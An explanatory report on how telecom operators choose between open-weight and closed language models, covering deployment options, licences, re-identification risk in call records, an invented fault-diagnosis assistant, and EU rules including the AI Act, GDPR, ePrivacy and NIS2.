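# Open-weight and closed large language models in telecom networks and other regulated infrastructure

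## Language models in a telecom network: the work, the data and one example

Companies that run telecom networks, power grids and similar infrastructure have begun to use large language models, computer programs that read and write text, to help their engineers and serve their customers. These companies, called operators, can get a model in two main ways. They can rent a closed model, which its developer (the organisation that trained it) keeps private and lets others use over a network connection, or they can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published, and run it on their own machines. The two options differ in who can see the operator's data, how much outsiders can learn about the model, what happens when a supplier withdraws, and cost.

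The choice between open-weight and closed models matters especially to telecom operators because they hold records on most of a country's people and their failures spread. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, a 2026 Samsung study by Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues, reviews the outages at Rogers in Canada in 2022, Optus in Australia in 2023 and AT&T in the United States in 2024. Together these outages cut off more than 100 million devices, blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls and cost over $100 million.

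### What a language model is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a procedure for turning text into more text. The weights set the strength of the connections between the model's small calculating units. To train the model, the developer feeds in huge amounts of text, has the model predict each next word, and lets an algorithm adjust the weights after errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the trained model costs far less, and anyone who has the weights and suitable software can do it, which is why it matters so much whether a developer publishes the weights.

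Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 characters of English for Claude models. The input text is called the prompt, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. Running a finished model in this way is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the model does not retain the text of a prompt. If whoever runs the machines stores that text, it can still end up in a log or in a later model's training data.

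An operator can adapt a general model to its field by fine-tuning, which continues the training on data from that field or company and so changes the model's weights. Retrieval does not change the weights. A search program finds relevant documents, such as three pages of an equipment manual, and puts them in the prompt for the model to answer from. An agent is a model that software connects to tools such as a database or a command line, so it can plan several steps, call a tool, read the result and continue.

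### The network and the work

A mobile network has three parts: the radio network, the core and the support systems. The radio network consists of the masts and base stations that exchange signals with phones, and the area one antenna serves is called a cell. The core is the set of computers that check each subscriber's identity, keep track of the phone and route its calls and data. The support systems collect alarms and performance figures, store the settings of every device, and handle orders and bills. Most operators buy this equipment from several manufacturers, each with its own formats and manuals.

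Some language models in telecom networks answer questions about technical documents. Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues (2026) point out in *OTel* that the specifications of 3GPP, the body that sets mobile standards, run to hundreds of thousands of pages. Answering one question about network behaviour may require several documents in several versions. Their project, a joint effort of AT&T, the operators' trade body GSMA and several universities, fine-tuned published models to answer such questions from retrieved passages and to decline when the passages do not contain the answer. Confidentiality is of little concern here because the source documents are public. It matters much more when a model summarises live alarms, which engineers find useful because one broken link can set off warnings in dozens of devices.

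Finding the root cause of a fault is harder. Zhou and colleagues give a sample input and answer in which a test car records a download speed of about 421 megabits per second on a road where it should be at least 600, and the model must choose among seven possible causes. The car never went faster than 38 km/h, below the 40 km/h threshold for treating speed as a possible cause. The cell had assigned the phone 177 resource blocks, which are units of radio capacity, above the threshold of 160. The phone had switched cells only once and had stayed within 86 metres of the mast. Those checks rule out four causes, and the answer given is a fifth, that the antenna points too steeply at the ground and leaves the far edge of the cell with weak coverage. An engineer can follow this and check every number, but the explanation gives no reason for rejecting the other two causes, interference from a neighbouring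 cell and a neighbour that would have served the phone better.

After diagnosing a fault, a model can also draft the change of settings to fix it. Whether it should be able to apply the change is a separate question. In their survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) place network operations agents on a scale. At the lowest level, a model only retrieves and summarises information. In the middle, it drafts changes for others to approve, and at the highest level it makes changes continuously and verifies the results. They found comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, and much less complete evidence the closer a system comes to acting on the network.

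Most use so far is in customer-facing and back-office work rather than in network operations. AT&T transcribes and analyses more than 300,000 customer calls a day, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T's AI advice* (2026). In March, GSMA (2026) reported that only 16% of generative AI deployments in telecoms had gone into network operations. (Generative AI produces text, images or code, and includes language models.) Yet networks account for 34% of operating costs, according to GSMA's *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality*.

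The 16% is a share of deployments, so a small trial counts as much as a system that handles millions of calls. The GSMA's later article also applies the figure to AI deployments in general, which is probably too broad, because operators have long used older kinds of AI in network maintenance, as GSMA's *Gen AI Summit* (2025) notes. The GSMA attributes the low share to general-purpose models that cannot read network data or standards accurately enough, but it said this while launching a programme of telecom models. It also lists equipment from many vendors, data in separate silos and very little tolerance for error, which would slow down even an excellent model. Operators are interested in using AI on their networks. In a GSMA Intelligence survey summarised in RCR Wireless News' *Five insights from GSMA Intelligence’s new report on AI-era assurance* (2026), 54% named autonomous fault resolution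 as a priority use for agents, nearly as many as the 57% who named automated complaint handling.

### The data

Four kinds of operator data concern customers: call records, location traces, subscriber identity data, and chats and support tickets. *Interplay between Telecommunications and Face-to-Face Interactions* uses the billing records of over a million Portuguese phone users, which give each call's time, duration, caller, recipient and the cell tower at each end. Call records leave out the conversation, but a call to a cancer clinic followed by one to a lawyer can still reveal private matters. Location traces list the towers a phone has used and when, which shows where its user lives and works and which nights they spend elsewhere. Subscriber identity data, such as names, addresses and the SIM card number that identifies a customer to the network, link the other records to a person. Chats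 and support tickets contain whatever customers think will help, from account numbers to the illness that makes a working phone urgent.

The other two kinds of data describe the network. Topology and configuration data show which site depends on which link and how the operator has set up each device, so a saboteur could use them to find where one cut would do the most damage. Security logs record logins, network addresses and blocked attacks, and an intruder could use them to work out what the defenders notice and what they miss. Removing customers' names does not make either kind safe to share. The legal duties also differ, because privacy law protects the people in the records and security rules protect the network.

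Bose and Adyapak (2026), of the equipment maker Ericsson, argue in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* that telecom data are riskier than medical or financial data because they are continuous and capture both movement and communication, which makes anonymity easy to break. Measurements support their point about anonymity. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) studied three months of call records from a million people, with each record reduced to a user code, an hour and an antenna. They drew random points from a person's records and counted how often those points matched nobody else. Two points singled out 69% of people, three points 93% and four points 98%.

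Farzanehfar and colleagues found that the share of people whom a few points single out falls only slowly as a dataset grows to a million people. El Emam, a critic of earlier work, had estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. When Farzanehfar and colleagues applied his method to a sample of 200,000 people from their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. Their own model, which reproduces the slow decline they measured, extrapolates to 93% for four points among 60 million people. The lower bound they derive mathematically is only 22%, or about 13 million people, though it rises to 87% with a fifth point. People in other places may also be harder to single out, since *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of Shenzhen,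 found nearly 75% unique from four points.

Call patterns can also identify people, even months later. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the records of 43,606 subscribers of one mobile carrier, then tested whether it could find a given person in data from a different period, under new pseudonyms. It succeeded 52% of the time using the person's calls and texts and those of their contacts, but only 15% of the time using the person's direct interactions alone. With the fuller data, it still succeeded 24% of the time after 20 weeks. An attacker therefore needs fairly detailed data about the target, but changing the pseudonyms doesn't prevent an attacker with that data from identifying people.

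### A fault-diagnosis assistant

An invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, makes the choice of model easier to examine. An operator has a fault-diagnosis assistant that handles 20,000 incidents a day. For each incident, ordinary software gathers the alarms, logs, configuration and customer tickets that seem relevant, about 15,000 tokens in all, and puts them into a prompt. The model then writes about 1,000 tokens proposing a cause and a remedy. An engineer reads the proposal and decides what to do; the assistant cannot change anything in the network.

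The workload comes to 300 million tokens read and 20 million written each day, or about 9.6 billion a month. This is large but realistic, since AT&T's models process more than a trillion tokens a month. A new incident arrives about every four seconds on average, but real faults come in bursts. If an engineer spent three minutes on each proposal, the reading alone would take 1,000 hours a day, the work of 125 people on eight-hour shifts. An operator with fewer people available would have engineers skim the proposals, which would make their review a weak safeguard against a wrong diagnosis.

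Each prompt mixes kinds of data that an operator would normally keep apart. At 3.5 characters a token, it would be about 50,000 characters, or around twenty printed pages, though logs full of codes and numbers usually break into shorter tokens than prose does. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese manufacturer ZTE's test of telecom models, uses data much like the network part of these prompts. It comes from live commercial networks and includes performance figures in 15-minute steps, snapshots of topology and settings, and fault logs. The researchers first ran subscriber numbers and GPS coordinates through an irreversible scrambling function, and an operator could do the same to its prompts. But if the same subscriber always gets the same code, the pattern of cells and hours survives, and that pattern identified people in the studies of call records. One fault report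 contains little of this pattern, but millions of reports stored for a year on one set of machines contain much more of it, along with a fairly complete picture of where the network is weak.

The operator must now decide whether to rent a closed model for this assistant or run an open-weight one. People who favour renting say that the best closed models are more capable than anything an operator can download, that the developer takes care of machines, updates and safety testing, and that most operators lack the staff to do this themselves. Louis Powell, who directs the GSMA's AI work and advocates open models, agrees about staffing. He says in Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers* that very few AI researchers work in telecom companies outside the United States and China. *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, 2026) reports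 that the company has already moved OpenAI's models from pilot to production in live calls, network automation and customer care. People who favour open weights answer that the operator's data need never leave its premises, that its engineers can examine the model, fine-tune it and add safeguards, and that no supplier can take it away. They also say that at hundreds of millions of tokens a day, owning the machines is cheaper than paying by the token. All these claims need testing, and several of them combine two separate questions, whether the developer has published the weights and whose machines the model runs on.

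## Open, closed, hosted and local: what each word means

Publishing a model's weights and letting operators run it on their own machines are different things, though people often treat them as the same. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on training data, ties the ability to run a model locally to the grade of access its developer gives. The link used to be close. When Google announced an on-site version of its Gemini models, Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that organisations obliged to keep their data on their premises had previously had only open-source models and tools. Google and other developers now install closed models at customers' sites, and cloud companies rent out open-weight ones, so both kinds of model can be hosted or local.

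| | On someone else's machines (hosted) | On machines the operator controls (local) |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed model** | Anthropic's Claude, reached through the developer's interface | Google's Gemini on a disconnected server at the customer's site |
| **Open-weight model** | Mistral Medium 3.5 on the servers of the chipmaker NVIDIA | Mistral Large 4, downloaded and run by the operator |

A model can move from one category to another. The French developer Mistral AI announced its new model on 6 October 2026 in *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, offering it through its own interface and promising the weights by the end of the month. Three days later, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times while Mistral's documentation still listed the weights and licence as coming soon. Mistral released the weights at the end of October, as announced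 in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. Until then, an operator that wanted to use the model for its fault-diagnosis assistant would have had to send its incident data to Mistral.

### Grades of release

When a developer offers a model only through an interface, the operator can inspect the model's answers and documentation, and can change its own prompts and the documents it retrieves. It can also fine-tune the model if the developer sells that service, but the developer keeps the altered weights. When the contract ends, the operator has its own records but cannot keep the model or pass it on. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) warns that commercial models change in ways their version names do not show, so a test from the spring may not describe the model in use in the autumn.

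A developer can also install a closed model at the customer's site. Customers of the Canadian developer Cohere use a licence key to download containers, which are packages holding a program and what it needs to run, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment* guide. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* explains that customers can run these on their own hardware, fine-tune the model there and disconnect the system from outside networks. The operator can then record all inputs and outputs and keep the same version for as long as the contract allows.

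But it holds that version on the developer's terms, which can be intrusive. Under Mistral AI's (2026) terms for products that run on customers' machines, customers whose subscription has a usage limit must report their usage every quarter. Once a year, on ten business days' notice, Mistral or an auditor it picks may enter the premises and examine the computer systems, and Mistral can order the destruction of any unauthorised copies. The customer must report a suspected leak of the weights immediately. Mistral keeps the right to audit for a year after the contract ends. A telecom operator that restricts entry to its network centres would want to negotiate the audit clause before signing.

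An operator can download published weights, but the licence determines what it may do with them. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) allows anyone to use, modify, publish and sell the model free of charge, except companies whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. Those companies have no rights under the licence, even to versions modified by others. They can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which it may refuse, or use the model on Mistral's servers. The limit is equivalent to $240 million a year, which a national mobile operator will nearly always exceed. Such an operator can still download the weights, but it needs a contract to use them, much like the buyer of a closed model installed on site. It still benefits from publication, because researchers outside large companies can study the model and report what they find.

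A permissive licence has no such exclusions. Apache 2.0, a common software licence, allows anyone to use, alter, keep and redistribute the material as long as they preserve the copyright and licence notices. Cohere released its Command A+ model under it in May 2026. Codersera's *Cohere Command A+* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes copying the weights once and moving them to a disconnected site, where the model never has to contact a licensing server. Cohere also distributes containers that need a licence key, so an operator has to check each model's licence and can't rely on the developer's reputation. Mistral's licences vary too. Large 4's predecessor came under Apache 2.0, while *Medium is the new large* (Willison, 2025) notes that Medium 3 was closed, although customers could run it themselves on four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in language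 models).

Even a permissive licence leaves some legal doubt. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Model Openness Framework* that Apache 2.0 and similar licences cover software code, whereas weights are data. They recommend open-data licences because no court has tested the point, and a developer might otherwise try to charge royalties once many companies depend on its model. The risk seems small for a model from an established developer. Missing licences are a more common problem. They cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, had no licence, so a company that uses one of these has no written permission to rely on.

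Developers of fully open models, such as OLMo and Apertus, publish the training data and code as well as the weights. An operator can then inspect the data and, with enough computing power, train a similar model.

If a new method works on full-size models, there could be a further grade of openness, in which an operator holds every weight of a model but lacks some of its abilities. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes models that behave like ordinary ones without a secret key and gain extra abilities with it. The key is a list of positions that the software uses to rearrange about 5% of the published weights. In one test, the model recalled 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and none without it. The developer has to build the mechanism in from the start of training. The models in the paper have 180 million and 650 million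 weights, compared with a trillion for Mistral Large 4.

### Whether open-weight models are "open source"

Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes the model's licence as open source with exceptions for companies with large revenue. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, would not accept that description. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, says anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible in practice, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

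Weights alone do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, whatever their licence. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers who tried out the definition passed OLMo, Pythia and three other models, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, among others. If a developer can't legally share some of its training data, a detailed description of that data is enough. For data that anyone may legally reshare, the answers require the developer to share it, while the definition requires only a list and a note of where to find it.

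Other critics say the definition demands too little. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that training data is the source code of a neural network, because developers program the model with it, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that engineers modify a trained model by training it further, which requires the weights and code more than the original data. It adds that a rule requiring all the data would shut open source out of fields such as medicine. Telecoms would have the same problem, since no operator could publish training data that included its subscribers' call records.

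Both sides are partly right, because the value of the training data depends on what an operator wants to do. An operator can adapt a model without the original data, as the OTel team did with its telecom models, but the data is much more useful than the developer's description of it for checking whether the base model learned from something false or malicious.

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell complains instead, in *Open Source When We Say So* (2024), that the Open Source Initiative has made its own approval part of what "open" means. The initiative does require terms that it has approved, but it reviews only legal documents and does not certify models, so an operator can't look a model up on an official list. According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), the definition is valuable mainly because it takes a clear position on what is not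 open source, and that is probably the most a buyer can take from it.

White and colleagues offer a finer measure. They separate openness, which depends on the licences, from completeness, which depends on how many of 17 components the developer releases, and they sort releases into classes:

- Class III, the lowest, needs the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results and short descriptions of the model and its data.
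- Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I adds the training data, the code that processed it and versions of the model saved during training.

A release fails a class if any component required for that class has a restrictive licence, and it fails every class if the weights themselves are restricted. White and colleagues therefore classify BLOOM, a research model whose licence restricts its use, as "source-available" rather than open. The Open Source Initiative describes its own requirements as a threshold within these classes, which falls somewhere between Class II and Class I because its definition requires the data-processing code but not every dataset. Slides from the developers' conference FOSDEM match the classes to what a user can do. Class III is enough to fine-tune a model and build a product on it, Class II lets the user check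 the developer's test results, and a full audit needs Class I. An operator will find this more useful than the dispute over the name, since it can decide which of these things it intends to do and then look for the matching files.

### Closed models on site, open models for rent

Google Distributed Cloud is a range of systems for customers' own buildings. In August 2025, Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version, which has no connection to the internet or to Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google named the Japanese telecom operator KDDI among the early customers. Google also offers a connected version. In April 2026, Sambi's *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* announced that the latest Gemini Flash models, which are faster and cheaper than Google's top models, were available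 on it in preview.

With the connected version, a model can be in the operator's building without being fully under the operator's control. Sambi describes this version as Google-managed software on the customer's own hardware, while Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* documentation describes the hardware as Google-managed too. In both descriptions, Google helps run the system, and the operator has to check the contract and the network settings to find out what Google's staff and software can see and change.

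Cohere will install its models in a virtual private cloud, which is a walled-off part of a cloud company's data centre. The customer controls the software there, and the cloud company owns the machines. Cohere says this protection is somewhat less rigorous than on the customer's own hardware.

Renting an open-weight model is simpler, but it can involve two sets of terms. According to NVIDIA's page *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*, NVIDIA's own terms govern its trial service, and Mistral's modified MIT licence governs use of the model. The 2025 version of that licence covers copies from third parties. If the Medium 3.5 licence does too, a large operator might need Mistral's permission even when it rents the model from NVIDIA.

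Confidential computing protects data while someone else's machine is processing it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or on its way across a network, but a computer has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it from memory. A processor built for confidential computing decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the code it has loaded. The software releases the key to the data only if the statement matches the expected code.

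Buck says in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that this technology hides prompts and fine-tuning data even from the people who run the infrastructure. He announced it for Gemini on customers' sites and, in preview, for rented machines in Google's public cloud. It has limits, but where it works, it makes a hosted model more like a local one in terms of who can read the data.

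Model owners can also use this protection to guard their models against unauthorised access, according to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*. When Gemini runs in an operator's building, the operator's own engineers have access to the machine, but the same mechanism can keep the weights from them. This makes it safer for a developer to put a valuable closed model on a customer's premises.

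### Hard cases

Suppose the fault-diagnosis assistant uses an open-weight model on a cloud company's servers in another country. The operator's alarms, configurations and customer tickets go abroad with every prompt, just as they would with a closed model on the same servers. In Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*, John Mao of the data company Vast Data says that a downloaded model has no connection back to the lab that built it. This is true of the weights, which are only numbers, and it addresses the fear that a Chinese model will send an operator's data to China, but this operator hasn't downloaded the model. Because the weights are published, it can download the same model and run it elsewhere. Until it does, it has to trust the host to run the published weights and not a compressed copy that gives slightly different answers.

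A closed model can run on an air-gapped server in the operator's own data centre. The developer then can't read the prompts, and it can't alter the model or switch it off over a network. Updates arrive only when somebody carries them in. But the operator and independent researchers know no more about how the model works inside than a customer who rents it. The operator can't move the model to another supplier's machines unless the contract allows it, and must stop using the model when its licence ends. Such a model is both local and closed, and "on-premises" describes only where it runs.

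A model that an operator has fine-tuned from someone else's base model is harder to label. White and colleagues call only the originator of the base model a "producer", and count a company that fine-tunes it as a "consumer". This fits because the operator knows what data was used in the last stage of training, but only as much about the rest as the base model's developer has disclosed. The base model's licence still applies. White and colleagues warn that people publish fine-tuned versions of restricted models under Apache 2.0, which the original licence does not permit, and that companies using those versions may face legal consequences. An operator that downloads a telecom model should therefore trace its licence back to the base model. If the operator fines-tunes an open model on its own fault records and keeps the result to itself, the new model is closed to everyone else, although the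 operator holds its weights and the base model remains open.

### What comes from the weights and what from the machines

White and colleagues repeat a common list of five properties that set open models apart: more people can get access to them, users can customise them more, users can adapt and run them locally, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the developer cannot monitor their use. Some of these properties no longer distinguish open models from closed models installed on site. Gemini on an air-gapped server also runs locally without Google being able to monitor its use, and Cohere's customers can fine-tune its models on their own hardware.

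Much of the case for open weights in the fault-diagnosis example is therefore a case for running the model locally. A closed model run locally can also keep the operator's data on site, avoid changing without notice, and keep working when a cable to the outside fails, which is when the operator is likely to need it most. Any saving from owning the machines also comes from running locally, although a closed model's licence fee may reduce it.

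An operator needs published weights to fine-tune a model with any method it likes or to change hosts without asking the developer. Its engineers and outside researchers also need them to examine the numbers inside the model. All of this is possible on rented machines if the licence allows it. Finding out what the model learned from requires a fully open release, because neither published weights nor local running reveals it.

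An operator can be sure that no supplier will take a model away only if it has a copy on machines it controls and a licence that covers that copy. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Whether Large 4 gives a large telecom operator that security depends on the licence. Under terms like those of 2025, the operator would need Mistral's consent from the first day.

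## What the law asks of an operator that uses a language model

An operator that uses a language model must comply with the model's licence and with laws on AI, personal data and network security. None of the main laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a telecom operator to run its model locally or to choose one with published weights. The closest thing to a ban on hosted models is a British regulation that keeps certain network-analysis tools out of four countries. Otherwise, an operator may use any kind of model if it can show that it controls the risks, which is easier under some arrangements than others.

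### When the EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Public telecom networks count as digital infrastructure.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed their start for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator that launches its fault-diagnosis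 assistant in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, an operator with its own copy can choose when to replace the model, while a customer of a hosted model may have to do so when the developer retires the old version.

The same regulation rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's preamble states that tools meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation have no safety function.

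In May 2026, before the new definition became law, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) proposed a narrow reading of "safety component" for infrastructure. The component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevent physical harm to people or property. Tools that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify, nor do tools used solely for cybersecurity. The operator must also be a company that its government has designated as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the same system is not high-risk if a company without that designation uses it. An operator that wants to keep its designation secret from a supplier can write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents.

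The draft lists several telecom uses as not high-risk: managing trouble tickets, optimising the network, predicting its load, and answering maintenance questions from technical guides. The only high-risk example under digital infrastructure is a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre. An assistant that reads alarms and tickets and proposes a cause is similar to the excluded uses.

The examples for electricity are harder to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but one that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, because staff decide what to do and the warning is one of several safeguards. A power company's version of the fault-diagnosis assistant would fit either description.

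An operator can't treat the draft as settled law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the companion document on general principles, says that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and warns that a company that departs from them will need written reasons.

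Customer service can carry more legal risk than fault diagnosis. The draft treats a call-centre system as high-risk if it infers customers' emotions from their voices, even when the company only wants satisfaction statistics. The rule covers inferences from biometric data such as the sound of a voice, so it appears not to cover a model that labels a written complaint as angry.

### What a high-risk system would require

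The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A telecom operator that builds an assistant around someone else's model for its own engineers can be both. As a provider, it would have to manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and test accuracy and security before use.

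According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the system's instructions for use, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, keep logs for at least six months and notify affected workers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the Act's requirement that the people who oversee the system have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisation chart does not prove this. A company needs a named reviewer, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

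The logging duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. An operator that runs its model locally controls all the logs and must keep them. If it rents the model, the host may hold some of them, which reduces the operator's legal duty but also leaves it with less evidence. After a wrong diagnosis, an operator would want the exact prompt, model version and answer, so it should save these itself or secure them in the contract, regardless of the Act's minimum.

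A company that buys an AI system can become its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A general assistant is easy to repurpose in this way. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the Commission would class a general-purpose system as high-risk if high-risk uses are foreseeable and its provider has not clearly excluded them. Suppliers therefore have a reason to exclude infrastructure safety uses in their terms, and a customer that ignores the exclusion takes on the provider's duties.

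The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and supply information. Under a change made by the 2026 regulation, it can be fined for failing to do so. This helps an operator that has built on a closed system, because the operator cannot document what its supplier keeps secret.

### What the model's developer owes, and when fine-tuning changes that

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, separately from the systems that companies build with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since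 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

Developers of open models do not have to write technical documentation, give information to companies building on the model, or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and distribute the model freely, the developer does not charge for it, and the weights and architecture are public. It does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations is in this category.

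An operator that downloads an exempt open model may have no one to ask about it, whereas the developer of a closed model has a legal duty to explain it to operators that rent it. An operator with the open model's weights can run its own tests, but the weights do not come with a statement of intended uses. A licence that shuts out large companies, as Mistral's 2025 licence does, probably fails the test of free use. The developer would then owe the full documentation, which would partly make up for large operators having to negotiate a licence.

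The European Commission treats an operator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, the operator has to document only its own changes and new data. An operator that keeps the model in-house may still be covered, because the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others.

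Developers often do not publish how much computation they used to train a model. When the figure is unknown, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the threshold as a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

Most operators would fine-tune on a small, carefully chosen sample and never come near any of these limits. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token. Suppose the operator fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights, all of them active for every token, on one month of the invented assistant's prompts and answers, which is 9.6 billion tokens. One pass through the data takes about 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a fifth of the lower fallback limit. A full year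 of data would take about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup>, twice the limit. An operator that wanted to train on that much data would benefit from choosing a model whose developer discloses its training computation, because the limit would then be a third of that figure, which for a model of this size is likely to be far higher than the fallback.

### Personal data and the secrecy of communications

The AI Act leaves Europe's privacy laws in place. The main ones for telecom operators are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data of every kind, and the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, which protects communications. Each member state has written the directive into its national law.

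Under Article 28 of the GDPR, an operator may have another company process personal data on its behalf only under a contract that limits that company to the operator's instructions, binds its staff to confidentiality, controls its use of subcontractors and lets the operator audit it. Sending the data outside the European Economic Area needs a further legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses. European data protection authorities also count remote access from outside the area as a transfer, so a model in the operator's own building can raise the same issue if a supplier's engineer outside the area can open its logs.

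The ePrivacy Directive is stricter about the data telecom networks produce. Article 6 requires operators to erase or anonymise traffic data, such as who called whom and when, once they no longer need it to carry the communication. It makes exceptions for billing and, with the customer's consent, for marketing and extra services. Only people acting under the operator's authority may handle the data, for purposes such as traffic management, customer enquiries and fraud detection. Article 9 allows operators to process more precise location data only if it is anonymous or the customer has consented to its use for a service.

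The directive's preamble allows operators to process traffic data "in individual cases" to detect technical failures. A prompt about one fault and the few customers it affects fits this wording. Keeping a year of prompts to fine-tune the assistant fits much less well, because the operator would still hold customers' data long after the faults were repaired. Running the model locally does not solve this problem, since the rule limits the operator's own use as well as its suppliers'.

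The directive allows an operator to use a hosted model if the host works under the operator's authority. In *Probst* (2012), the Court of Justice let a telecom company pass traffic data to a firm that had bought its unpaid bills, as long as the contract kept the firm under the company's control and limited it to the data it needed. A host that uses prompts to improve its own models would have trouble meeting that test.

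Operators working in several countries have to satisfy several such regimes. Bose and Adyapak recommend modular systems that an operator can adapt to each one, such as the GDPR or India's data protection law. They also suggest rating each application separately for each type of risk. A network fault assistant might reach the fifth level for security but only the second for privacy if it is unclear whether customers have consented.

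### Network security law in the EU and the UK

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers telecom operators of every size, as well as energy, water and other essential sectors. Article 21 requires them to manage security risks in their supply chains, considering each direct supplier's weaknesses and development practices, but doesn't specify which suppliers to use. A company that hosts a model for an operator is clearly a direct supplier. The developer of a downloaded model may have no contract with the operator, but the operator must still manage the risk from the model's files because it is responsible for the security of its own systems.

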